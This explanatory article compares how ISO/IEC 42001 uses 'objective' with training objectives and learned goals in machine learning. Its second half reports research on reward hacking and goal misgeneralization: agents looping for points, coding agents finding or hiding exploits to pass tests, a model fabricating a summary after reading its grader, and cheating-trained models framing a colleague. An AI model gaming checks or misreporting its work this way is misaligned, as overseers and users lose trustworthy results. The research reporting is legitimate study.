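# Organizational objectives and system objectives in ISO/IEC 42001

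## What is ISO/IEC 42001, and what does it mean by an objective?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its work with artificial intelligence (AI). It contains requirements for an "AI management system", which is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organization uses to direct that work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the standard. A company, hospital or ministry that follows it can ask an outside body to certify that it does.

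In ISO/IEC 42001, the word "objective" appears from the scope statement to the last annex and means a result that the organization wants to achieve. Engineers who build AI systems use the same word for the mathematical function that training optimizes (the training objective). Some researchers also worry about the learned goal, which is whatever a trained system's behaviour actually tends towards. A manager can report that the AI objectives are on track while an engineer reports that the objective has stopped falling, and both can be right. How far the standard distinguishes these meanings depends on its exact wording, much of which is older than any standard on AI.

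### Publication, adoption and certification

SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology, prepared the text. National standards bodies voted on the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), from 6 October to 1 December 2023, and the first edition came out later that month. India adopted it in July 2024 as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which reproduces the international text without deviations.

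The European standards organization CEN approved the text on 13 March 2026. The European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) carries a notice of approval "without any modification", so it keeps SC 42's 2023 definitions, including the one for "objective". The national bodies of 34 countries had until September 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

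Certification is voluntary. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that an accredited body usually audits the organization, and that the certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits. The auditor must be independent of the work it audits. DQS, a certification body, says it assesses conformity and does not design or implement the management systems it certifies. The certificate attests to the organization's processes. Dhiman contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the roles of those who supply or deploy them, so a certificate cannot substitute for legal conformity. A certified organization has shown that it sets and pursues objectives in an orderly way, but this does not establish what its models learned.

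### Which sentences bind

In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, under the drafting rules of ISO and IEC. An auditor can record a nonconformity, the standard's term for an unfulfilled requirement, against a sentence with "shall", but not on the basis of a "should" alone. Most of the notes use "can", and they explain or suggest without adding requirements.

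Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, which cover the organization's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, evaluation and improvement. Four annexes follow. Annex A is a table of 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or modify risk, such as a required process or document. The table groups the controls and states each group's aim in one sentence, called a control objective. Dhiman counts nine control objectives, but the table has ten, because the group on the AI system life cycle has two parts, each with its own objective.

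Annex B explains how to implement the controls in Annex A. It is "normative", meaning that it formally belongs to the standard's provisions, yet almost all of it is worded with "should". For instance, under one control in Annex A the organization "shall document a policy" for AI, and Annex B repeats the control with "should document" before advising on what the policy might contain. One control, on data preparation, keeps its "shall" in Annex B, presumably by oversight. Clause 6.1.3 requires the organization to consider the guidance in Annex B, but the organization may depart from it without having to justify doing so. Annexes C and D are "informative" and impose no requirements. Annex C lists objectives and sources of risk that an organization can consider, and Annex D covers use across sectors and alongside other management systems.

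Nor does an organization have to adopt every control in Annex A. Clause 6.1.3 lays out a sequence:

1. Choose how to treat the risks that the risk assessment has found.
2. Work out which controls the treatment needs.
3. Compare these with Annex A, to make sure that nothing necessary is missing.
4. Add controls of one's own where Annex A falls short.
5. Write a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding them.

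The statement of applicability is the main document in which an organization commits to particular controls. Two organizations can conform to the standard with quite different controls, provided that each can justify its choice in light of its own risks.

### The template behind the text

SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001 using the harmonized structure, a set of clause numbers, titles, core text and core definitions that ISO requires its management system standards to share. ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security use it too. The shared structure is meant to let an organization run one management system that satisfies several standards at once, and Annex D recommends such integration.

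ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use*, a draft of March 2023, is a template for management system standards (MSS). It prints "XXX" wherever a committee has to insert the name of its discipline, and its suggestions include energy, road traffic safety, food safety, environment and quality. SC 42 inserted "AI". ISO never issued the draft as a separate guide and deleted the project in February 2026, but the published ISO/IEC 42001 matches it almost word for word on the points relevant here. Clause 4.1 even includes a sentence about climate change that the draft proposed for every management system standard.

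The rules for these standards (ISO/IEC, 2021) let a committee add its own requirements and definitions to the shared text. If it changes or deletes a shared definition or a note to one, it must report and justify the change. It need not do so when it adds a note, because the rules do not treat that as a deviation. The committee's drafts show shared text in blue and its own text in black, but the published version need not keep the colors. Readers of ISO/IEC 42001 therefore cannot tell from the page which sentences SC 42 wrote for AI and which it took from the shared text, which is also used for food safety.

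Comparing the standard with its draft helps show which of some of the text came from the harmonized structure and which SC 42 added. Clause 3, on terms, has 26 entries. The first twenty come from the harmonized structure. SC 42 added the other six, four of them taken from other standards: control, governing body, information security, AI system impact assessment, data quality and statement of applicability. Clause 3 also brings in the definitions of ISO/IEC 22989, the companion vocabulary for AI, but "objective" is one of the twenty terms from the harmonized structure.

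In clause 4.1, SC 42 added a duty to consider the intended purpose of the organization's AI systems, meaning the use that a provider or organization intends for them. This is about the closest the main clauses come to addressing what a system is for. ISO/IEC rules help explain why, since they bar a management system standard from including product specifications, test methods or performance levels for the things an organization makes. A requirement on how to choose a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) would be hard to reconcile with that exclusion, but a requirement to have some process for choosing one would not. The exclusion therefore explains the lack of engineering detail, but not why the standard leaves out the subject altogether.

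### "Result to be achieved"

Entry 3.6 defines an objective as a "result to be achieved". The definition doesn't specify whose result it is, or who or what is to achieve it. On its own, it would cover a sales target and, read loosely, checkmate as the goal of a chess program.

The neighbouring entries mostly clarify whose objectives are meant. Entry 3.1 defines an organization as a person or group with functions, responsibilities and relationships "to achieve its objectives". A policy is an organization's intentions and direction, as its top management formally expresses them. A management system serves to establish policies and objectives, and the processes to achieve them. In all of these entries, objectives belong to people, individually or in groups, and nothing in clause 3 gives an objective to a machine.

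Four notes follow the definition. Note 1 allows objectives to be strategic, tactical or operational. Note 2 allows them to relate to different disciplines, such as finance or the environment, and to apply to the whole organization or only to "a project, product or process". An AI system can be a product, so an organization can set itself the objective that its chatbot resolve 80 per cent of customer complaints without a human agent. This is an organizational objective in the sense of entry 3.6, and it is also a system objective because its content is something that people want the system to achieve. Note 2 does not cover the learned goal, because the note concerns results that somebody has decided to pursue.

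Note 3 lists other ways of expressing an objective: as an intended result, a purpose, an operational criterion or an AI objective, or by similar words such as "aim, goal, or target". This is harmless and even helpful in ordinary management writing, since firms do call the same thing a goal in one document and a target in the next. But AI researchers also use "goal" when they ask what a trained system is actually pursuing. Because Note 3 makes "goal" and "objective" near-synonyms, anyone who wanted to use the standard's vocabulary to contrast the organization's objective with the system's goal would first have to redefine the terms.

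"Target" is a more modest case: it is on Note 3's list, but it can have a machine-learning sense elsewhere in the same document. Annex B lists the labelling of "target variables" among common ways to prepare data. A target variable is the quantity that a model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. It is not a result that management has set out to achieve, and a lender that predicts defaults does not aim for them. A technically trained reader will not be confused, but the document does not mark the change in meaning.

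"AI objective" could mean an objective about AI or an objective that an AI has. Under Note 4, the organization sets AI objectives, consistent with its AI policy, to achieve specific results, which excludes the second reading for the purposes of the standard. A careful reader can therefore find out what the term means.

Note 4's usefulness for AI looks like luck, rather than a sign that SC 42 had seen the danger and dealt with it. ISO prints the same four notes in its harmonized structure, with "XXX" in place of "AI", and quotes ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, as a model. The 2015 edition of ISO 14001 already had the notes, eight years before ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. Its Note 4 says that the organization sets its objectives consistent with its environmental policy, but nobody in that field was likely to think that the environment sets objectives.

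For most disciplines on the template's list, filling in the blank produces a phrase with only one sensible reading. A quality objective is an objective about quality, since quality has no objectives of its own. AI may be the first subject to go into the blank that many people describe as having objectives, and engineers describe it that way every day without any philosophical commitment. An "AI objective" could therefore be an organization's objective about AI or an objective of the AI system itself, and the template contains no warning about this ambiguity. ISO advises drafters at some length on several other entries, for example to mark clearly any use of "organization" in a different sense and to remember that disciplines have their own long-standing understandings of risk, but the advice for "objective" reads "No additional guidance".

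SC 42 could easily have gone further and distinguished an objective for AI from the objective of an AI. The template invites committees to give their discipline's own kind of objective a separate entry, as ISO 14001 does for "environmental objective". ISO/IEC 42001 has no entry for "AI objective", although the term appears in its clauses on leadership, policy, risk assessment and planning. The omission loses little content, since the environmental entry adds almost nothing to what Note 4 already covers, but a separate entry would have been a natural place to draw the distinction. SC 42 could also have drawn it in a fifth note, which the rules allowed without any justification.

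### What clause 6.2 asks of an AI objective

Clause 6.2 requires the organization to establish AI objectives "at relevant functions and levels". The organization decides whether they belong with the board, the data science team, the purchasing department or all of them. Apart from the word "AI" and a closing note, nothing in the clause is specific to AI, and it could apply equally well to energy or quality objectives.

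A hypothetical bank scores loan applications with a trained model. Its AI policy commits it to treating applicants fairly, and under that policy it sets an AI objective. By the end of the year, the rate at which the model wrongly rejects creditworthy applicants should differ by no more than two percentage points between age groups.

Item a) of the clause requires consistency with the AI policy, and the bank's objective meets this requirement because it makes the commitment to fairness specific. Clause 5.2 requires top management to write a policy that provides a framework for setting objectives. The objective therefore depends on the policy, which depends on management's intentions, and people make the decisions at every step.

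Item b) requires objectives to be "measurable (if practicable)". Summaries of such standards often speak of measurable targets, which slightly overstates the requirement in ISO/IEC 42001. The bank's two percentage points can be measured, but an objective such as "staff who override the model should feel free to do so" might not be sensibly measurable, and the words in parentheses allow it. Measurability is not very demanding in any case, because the standard defines performance as a "measurable result" and notes that it can relate to qualitative as well as quantitative findings.

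Under item c), the objective must take applicable requirements into account. A requirement is broadly a need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory. For the bank, these would include discrimination law and probably also its contracts and what its customers may reasonably expect.

Item d) requires objectives to be monitored, without the qualifier "if practicable", so the requirement covers even objectives that can't practicably be measured. Monitoring means determining the status of a system, process or activity. ISO explains in its advice to drafters that this can involve measurement but need not. The bank would therefore have to monitor its override culture even without measuring it, perhaps through interviews.

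The remaining items are administrative. The organization must communicate the objective (item e), update it as appropriate (item f) and keep it available as documented information (item g). Item e does not specify an audience, and under clause 7.4 the organization decides what it communicates, when, with whom and how. Item g matters most to an auditor, who can ask to see the objective in writing.

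The clause then requires the organization to plan what it will do, what resources it needs, who will be responsible, when the work will be complete and how it will evaluate the results. The bank might put its head of credit risk in charge, pay for an analysis of past decisions, schedule a review in the autumn and have an independent team compare error rates across age groups. These requirements suit an organizational objective but make little sense for a training objective, which doesn't need a person in charge or a deadline.

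The bank's engineers trained the model to predict repayment, say by reducing the gap between its predictions and what past borrowers did. The fairness objective need not appear in that calculation. The bank can meet clause 6.2 by adding it to the calculation, adjusting the model's approval threshold, or having people review rejected applications from the affected groups. All three serve the AI objective, but only the first changes the training objective. The clause allows any of them, which suits a management standard but also makes a well-kept list of AI objectives weak evidence about what anyone trained a system to do.

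A note at the end of the clause refers to Annex C for a list of AI objectives relating to risk management, and to the controls in Annex A on objectives for responsible development and use. Unlike the rest of the clause, this note is specific to ISO/IEC 42001, because it cites that standard's own annexes.

### The uses of the word within the document

Outside its definition, "objective" occurs in several combinations. They differ in who sets the objective and in what it governs.

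| Use | What it refers to | Example in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational objective | A result the organization wants, whether or not it concerns AI | The organization documents a system's design "based on organizational objectives" (A.6.2.3) |
| AI objective | An objective the organization sets for its work with AI | Top management ensures that AI objectives suit the organization's strategic direction (5.1) |
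| Control objective | The aim of a group of controls | "To establish accountability within the organization" for its approach to AI (A.3) |
| Audit objective | What a particular internal audit is to find out | The organization defines "the audit objectives, criteria and scope" (9.2.2) |
| Objective for responsible development or use | An aim that guides how people build or use AI systems | Fairness, which developers should carry into data collection and model training (B.6.1.2) |

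The categories of objective overlap in places. The note to clause 6.2 presents the contents of Annex C as AI objectives, while the annex's title calls them "AI-related organizational objectives". The two labels are compatible because an AI objective is an organizational objective about AI. Objectives for responsible development overlap with AI objectives in the same way, and the guidance on them refers the reader back to clause 6.2. Control objectives differ in who writes them. SC 42 wrote the ones in the table, and an organization that selects a control also adopts its aim. The organization writes its own control objectives only if it designs further controls.

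One line in Annex A uses the word "objective" in two of these ways. The control objective for managing AI development is to ensure that the organization "identifies and documents objectives" for responsible design and development. The control objective is the purpose of a group of controls, while the objectives to be identified and documented are for the organization to choose. The sentence is still clear, which suggests that using the word in several ways is not a fault in itself. Readers can follow several kinds of objective as long as each kind has its own adjective or its own place in the document.

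In all five uses, people set the objective. The ten control objectives in Annex A support this. Half of them begin "To ensure that the organization", and none names a result for an AI system to achieve. When the standard describes what a system should do, it generally uses other terms, including "intended purpose", "intended use", "requirements" and "design goals". The phrase that best avoids confusion, "objectives with respect to AI systems", appears in a control on aligning policies. The words "with respect to" rule out the reading that the systems have the objectives, and the only drawback of using them throughout would have been a longer text.

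ISO/IEC 42001 never uses "objective" to mean a training objective, and no clause uses the word in a way that an auditor could honestly read in two ways. But a reader who comes from machine learning may misunderstand the phrase "AI objectives", and two colleagues from different fields may each take it in their own field's sense. They can resolve the ambiguity by checking definition 3.6 and its notes.

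### The warning attached to "performance"

SC 42 did notice a similar double meaning in the word "performance", which entry 3.11 defines as a "measurable result". The harmonized structure gives this entry two notes and ISO/IEC 42001 has three, so the third is SC 42's own. It states that "performance" refers both to results achieved by using AI systems and to results related to the AI management system, and that context makes the right interpretation clear.

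Context usually makes clear whether "performance" refers to the management system or to the AI systems, though not as reliably as the standard suggests. Clause 9.1 requires the organization to evaluate the performance of the AI management system, while Annex B discusses how some deployed systems "evolve their performance" as they continue to learn from new data. But clause 7.2 deals with the competence of people whose work affects the organization's "AI performance", and clause 7.3 requires staff to know the benefits of improving it. In these clauses, the term could mean the accuracy of the models, the quality of the management, or both. The difference hardly matters for training staff, which may be why nobody resolved it.

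The entry for "objective" has no comparable note, which is curious because the two definitions are so alike. An objective is a result to be achieved, and performance is a measurable result. If an organization can measure two kinds of results, it presumably set out to achieve the same two kinds. The rules that let SC 42 add a note to one entry would also have let it add one to the other. One could argue that "objective" needed no note, because the document applies "performance" to systems as well as to management but never applies "objective" to what training optimizes. That usage is internally consistent, but the consistency is less helpful to an engineer who has used the word differently for an entire career and sees no reason to look it up.

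A note on the same pattern would have distinguished the results people seek by using AI systems from the results they seek in running the management system. People set both kinds of objective. The note would still have needed a separate sentence for the training objective, and neither category would have covered a learned goal, which is a tendency in the system's behaviour that may exist without anyone having set it.

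## What is an objective in machine learning, and what is a learned goal?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple credit-scoring model may have a few dozen parameters, and a large language model has billions. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the model's outputs score well on the training objective. Engineers choose this objective and write it down as a formula, but nobody writes down the learned goal.

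### How training works

In supervised learning, engineers have examples that come with the right answer. The bank that set a fairness objective under clause 6.2 has records of past loans and knows which borrowers repaid. Its training objective could be the average loss:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here n is the number of past loans and i is the index of one of them. The symbol x_i stands for what the bank knew about that applicant, y_i for what happened (1 for repayment, 0 for default) and θ for all the model's parameters. The model f_θ turns x_i into a predicted probability of repayment. The loss ℓ measures how bad that prediction was, and L(θ) is the average loss over all n loans.

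A common choice for ℓ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. If the model gave a borrower a 90 per cent chance of repaying and she repaid, the loss is 0.11. If she defaulted, the loss is 2.30, because the model had given default only a 10 per cent chance. Training usually starts from random parameters. The training program calculates how L would change if each parameter moved slightly, moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats. Training a language model begins in the same way, with a stretch of text as x_i and the next word or part of a word as y_i.

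Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody has a list of right answers but somebody can score an attempt. The model is then a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and researchers call the system that acts on it an agent. Training tries to raise the expected return:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

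The policy with parameters θ is π_θ, and τ is one complete run of situations and actions under that policy. The steps of the run go from t = 0 to T, and r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum in the brackets is the return from one run. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 10 at step 20 adds about 8.2 to the return, so an agent gets a higher return by reaching that reward sooner. E means the average over all the runs the policy might produce.

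A language model usually gets a single reward for a whole answer, which shortens the formula. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) gives a typical version:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

In this version, x is a prompt from a collection D, y is an answer the model generates for that prompt, and R(x, y) is the reward, a number between 0 and 1.

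### Where a language model's reward comes from

For programming tasks, R can come from running tests on the code. No such test exists for whether an answer is helpful or tactful, so developers ask people. They show a person two answers to the same prompt, record which one the person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, on many thousands of these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r_φ, where φ stands for its own parameters. The standard recipe turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

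$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r_\phi(x,a)-r_\phi(x,b)\right)}}$$

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the formula predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer a. Training adjusts φ to give high probability to the choices people made. This is supervised learning with an average loss, as in the bank example. Developers then typically freeze the reward model and use its score, perhaps rescaled, as the reward for the language model.

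The language model's training objective is thus another trained model's estimate of what some people preferred when they compared pairs of answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this step as compression because it reduces a rich set of human values to a single number. Hurried raters may prefer answers that merely look careful, and the reward model will then learn to score such answers highly.

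### Four meanings in one conversation

Suppose a hospital wants a language model that writes accurate summaries of patient records. That is the system objective. The training objective is the formula J with a particular reward model in it. The score is the value J reaches, say 0.83 by the end of training. The learned goal is what the summaries tend towards when doctors use the system, which might be accuracy or the appearance of thoroughness that raters liked.

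The hospital can write down what it wants and the formula used in training, and it can log the score. It has to infer the learned goal from the model's behavior or from what researchers find inside the model. The score alone doesn't reveal that goal, because it depends only on how the model does against the formula on the training prompts. A high score can occur with specification gaming, where the formula fails to capture what the hospital wanted and the model exploits the gap. It can also occur when the formula is right for every training prompt but the model has learned a different goal that happens to coincide with it on those prompts. If the model then competently pursues that other goal in new situations, the failure is called goal misgeneralization.

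### Equal rewards, different goals

A hypothetical game illustrates this coincidence. It has 100 training levels, each with a coin worth 10 points at the right-hand end. One policy walks to the coin, and another walks right until it reaches the wall. Ignoring the discount, both earn 10 points in every level, so J is 10 for both. More training on the same levels can't distinguish between them, because J depends only on the rewards, which are identical.

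Now the designers scatter the coins, so that walking right along the floor reaches the coin in one level out of four. The policy that walks to the coin still earns an average of 10 points per level, and the policy that walks right earns an average of 2.5.

If the reward doesn't determine which of the two policies training favours, something else must. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealized model that mixes several fixed policies, where training can change only each policy's weight. Each weight is derived from a raw score, which changes during training at a rate equal to the policy's weight times the difference between the policy's reward and the mixture's average reward.

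Suppose the mixture starts as 50 per cent walking right, 30 per cent walking to the coin and 20 per cent standing still. The first two earn 10 and standing still earns nothing, so the average reward is 8. The raw score for walking right rises at a rate of 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1, and the score for walking to the coin rises at 0.3 × (10 − 8) = 0.6, while the score for standing still falls at 1.6. Standing still disappears from the mixture, as it should. But walking right also increases its lead over walking to the coin, although the two earn the same reward, because it started with a larger share. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this happens in general among equally rewarded policies in their idealized model.

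Barzdukas and colleagues also built the situation into a real language model, Gemma 3 1B. They first fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, with roughly equal probability. The same questions appeared with either label A or label B. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 0.40 to zero. Because they trained both characters into the model themselves, the experiment shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

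### Two cases from video games

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Players understand the aim to be finishing quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that its researchers trained on those points, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it did well on the objective it was trained on, scoring on average 20 per cent more than human players.

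Google DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to the real aim. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means that each position has a value and the agent's reward for moving is the change in value. Apart from discounting, these rewards add up to zero over a full circle, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave rewards on every lap.

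In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes training the agent to start at the left of each level and get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When tested on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, the agent dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

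| | CoastRunners | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | Finish the race quickly | Collect the coin |
| Training objective | Points for hitting targets | 10 points for reaching the coin |
| Score in training | About 20 per cent above human players | High, since the agent reliably reached the coin |
| What the behaviour tended towards | Hitting three targets in a loop | Reaching the right-hand end |
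| What would have to change | The reward | The variety of training levels |

Small changes to the training levels can greatly reduce this failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level. But someone first has to realize that the coin should be moved. That is easy in a game with one coin and one wall, but it may be harder to work out what to vary in a hospital's records or a bank's loan book.

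The CoinRun results also show that a success rate can be misleading about whether an agent has learned a goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference might come only from better skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and the trained agent kept moving to the right after missing a coin.

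"Move right" is a guess about what the agent had learned, and "move to the wall" would fit the same runs. Langosco and colleagues tested the two explanations by making the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases. Yet the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of the system had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so it isn't obvious that the system had a single goal.

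### Reward hacking in language models

Specification gaming is commonly called reward hacking in work on language models. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), it happens because the reward only partly specifies the objective, so training reinforces a trick that satisfies the reward just as it would reinforce a real solution. The paper studies coding agents that have to repair a fault in a software project. If the people who built the exercise forgot to delete the project's later history, an agent can look up the repair there and pass the tests.

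*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looked for such behaviour in models that had finished training, using eight settings, five of them outside coding. In one, a customer service model has to give every customer a link for rating the conversation, and it games the specification if it withholds the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. In another, the model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the grading program checks only the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program and invented a summary of the missing article.

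Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all the leading models they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. To see whether training was responsible, they compared four pairs of models in which developers had made one from the other by further training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the rate of gaming was higher after the further training, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Greater ability may explain part of the increase, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

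Most of these models date from 2025, but newer ones still do this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The model concealed exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests, and METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

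Written rules leave gaps much as rewards do. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real regulations whose loopholes lawmakers had later closed, and removed the fixes. They then rewarded a model for good outcomes under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. The strategies it found during training matched 61 per cent of the fixes. But the same model without this training matched 54 per cent when the researchers drew as many answers from it, so most of this ability was there before the reward.

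Learning to cheat can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in 2025. Jose and Stastny replicated it in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest code would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then put the model in unrelated situations, including one where it could frame a colleague for a legal violation to expand its own role. Models that had learned to cheat scored higher on a combined measure of misconduct than models trained on a repaired version of the same problems.

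Jose and Stastny then repeated the training with one extra instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models also learned to cheat, but elsewhere they misbehaved only about as much as models that had never learned to. The problems and the reward for passing the tests were the same in both versions, but the models learned different things from them. The remedy is less certain than the problem, because another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from such instructions in other models.

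### Do models have goals at all?

Saying that the CoinRun agent "wants" to go right may be only a convenient way of speaking. According to Langosco and colleagues' summary, Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that it could become literally true. Training might produce a network that runs its own optimization process, for instance by generating possible plans and ranking them, which researchers call mesa-optimization. The standard it used to rank plans would be an objective inside the model, and could differ from the training objective. Goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, which Langosco and colleagues explicitly don't claim to have shown. Their agent may just have a strong habit of moving right.

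Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should not assume such a goal, if there is one, would be reward itself. In the usual kinds of reinforcement learning, reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. If an agent gets a reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the computations that produced that action, such as recognizing trash and carrying it. Training strengthens computations about reward only if the agent was already using them. An agent that had come to pursue tidy rooms would have a reason not to press a button that gave it reward, since pressing it would train the agent to stop tidying.

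Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as much for everything that goes along with high reward. If an agent gets its reward on reaching the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who care about many other things.

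A stronger objection is that a simple training method can produce a network that plans in more sophisticated ways than the method does, and that network could plan to get reward. Turner accepts that reward can become an agent's target and denies only that this happens by default. He also hadn't yet analysed agents that start as pretrained language models, which have been trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders before their first reinforcement learning task.

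Højmark and colleagues have since tested language models of this kind, using intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the program that grades the model's work rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse this. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

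This is good evidence that the late model's behaviour depended on how its training documents described the grader, and that this dependence grew during reinforcement learning. It does not show that the model valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader only as a means to something else. Turner's warning against assuming that trained agents seek reward still holds, but it looks weaker as a forecast about language models than it did in 2022.

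Others doubt that the question has a factual answer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because finding that a system has a goal shows only that a certain formal model fits the system. The definition that Langosco and colleagues use can be read this way, because it counts an agent as misgeneralizing if the agent earns little reward and its behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by a fixed rule that pursues nothing.

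*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a goal is a mental state that directs behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it and that combines with other goals and new knowledge. For example, a person who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can combine the two goals and train accordingly. The CoinRun agent probably would not have a goal in this sense, since nothing suggests that it could combine "go right" with anything else it learned.

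The difference matters in practice when a system faces a situation that nobody has tried. A system that plans towards an end should find new means when the old ones stop working, whereas one that only has learned habits should fail. But a learned goal in the thin sense, meaning what behaviour tends towards, can be identified without settling these disagreements. A doctor who relies on the hospital's summaries needs to know whether they tend towards accuracy, whatever goes on inside the model.

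### How far can anyone measure a learned goal?

Researchers can measure what a model tends to do in the situations they test, and they can sometimes predict what it will do in similar ones. They have no reliable way to determine a large model's goal by inspecting it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is "no established methodology" for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

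Prediction has worked best with small models. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used part of these results to give every object a score, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although the training objective did not require them. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so the latest training objective is an incomplete guide to what an agent has learned.

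*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a language model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. The scale runs from 0 for random actions to 1 for the best result that the model's separately tested skills allow. For example, a model that builds a 17-centimetre tower of blocks scores two thirds if random choices would give 15 centimetres and its skills would allow 18. Most models fell short of 1, often because they measured the blocks too few times. Unlike a plain success rate, the scale separates lack of effort from lack of skill, but it doesn't measure what a model pursues when nobody has given it a goal.

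Arghal and colleagues tested how a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigated a grid to a target square, and trained small programs called probes to read information from its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the target. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. An observer who counted only arrivals at the target would have recorded a success rate of 98.9 per cent and missed the model's tendency to move towards the key.

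Asking the model about its goal is even less reliable. Jose and Stastny trained some of their models on documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour. These models then described cheating favourably, even when an opponent argued against them. After learning to cheat, they also behaved worse than the other models.

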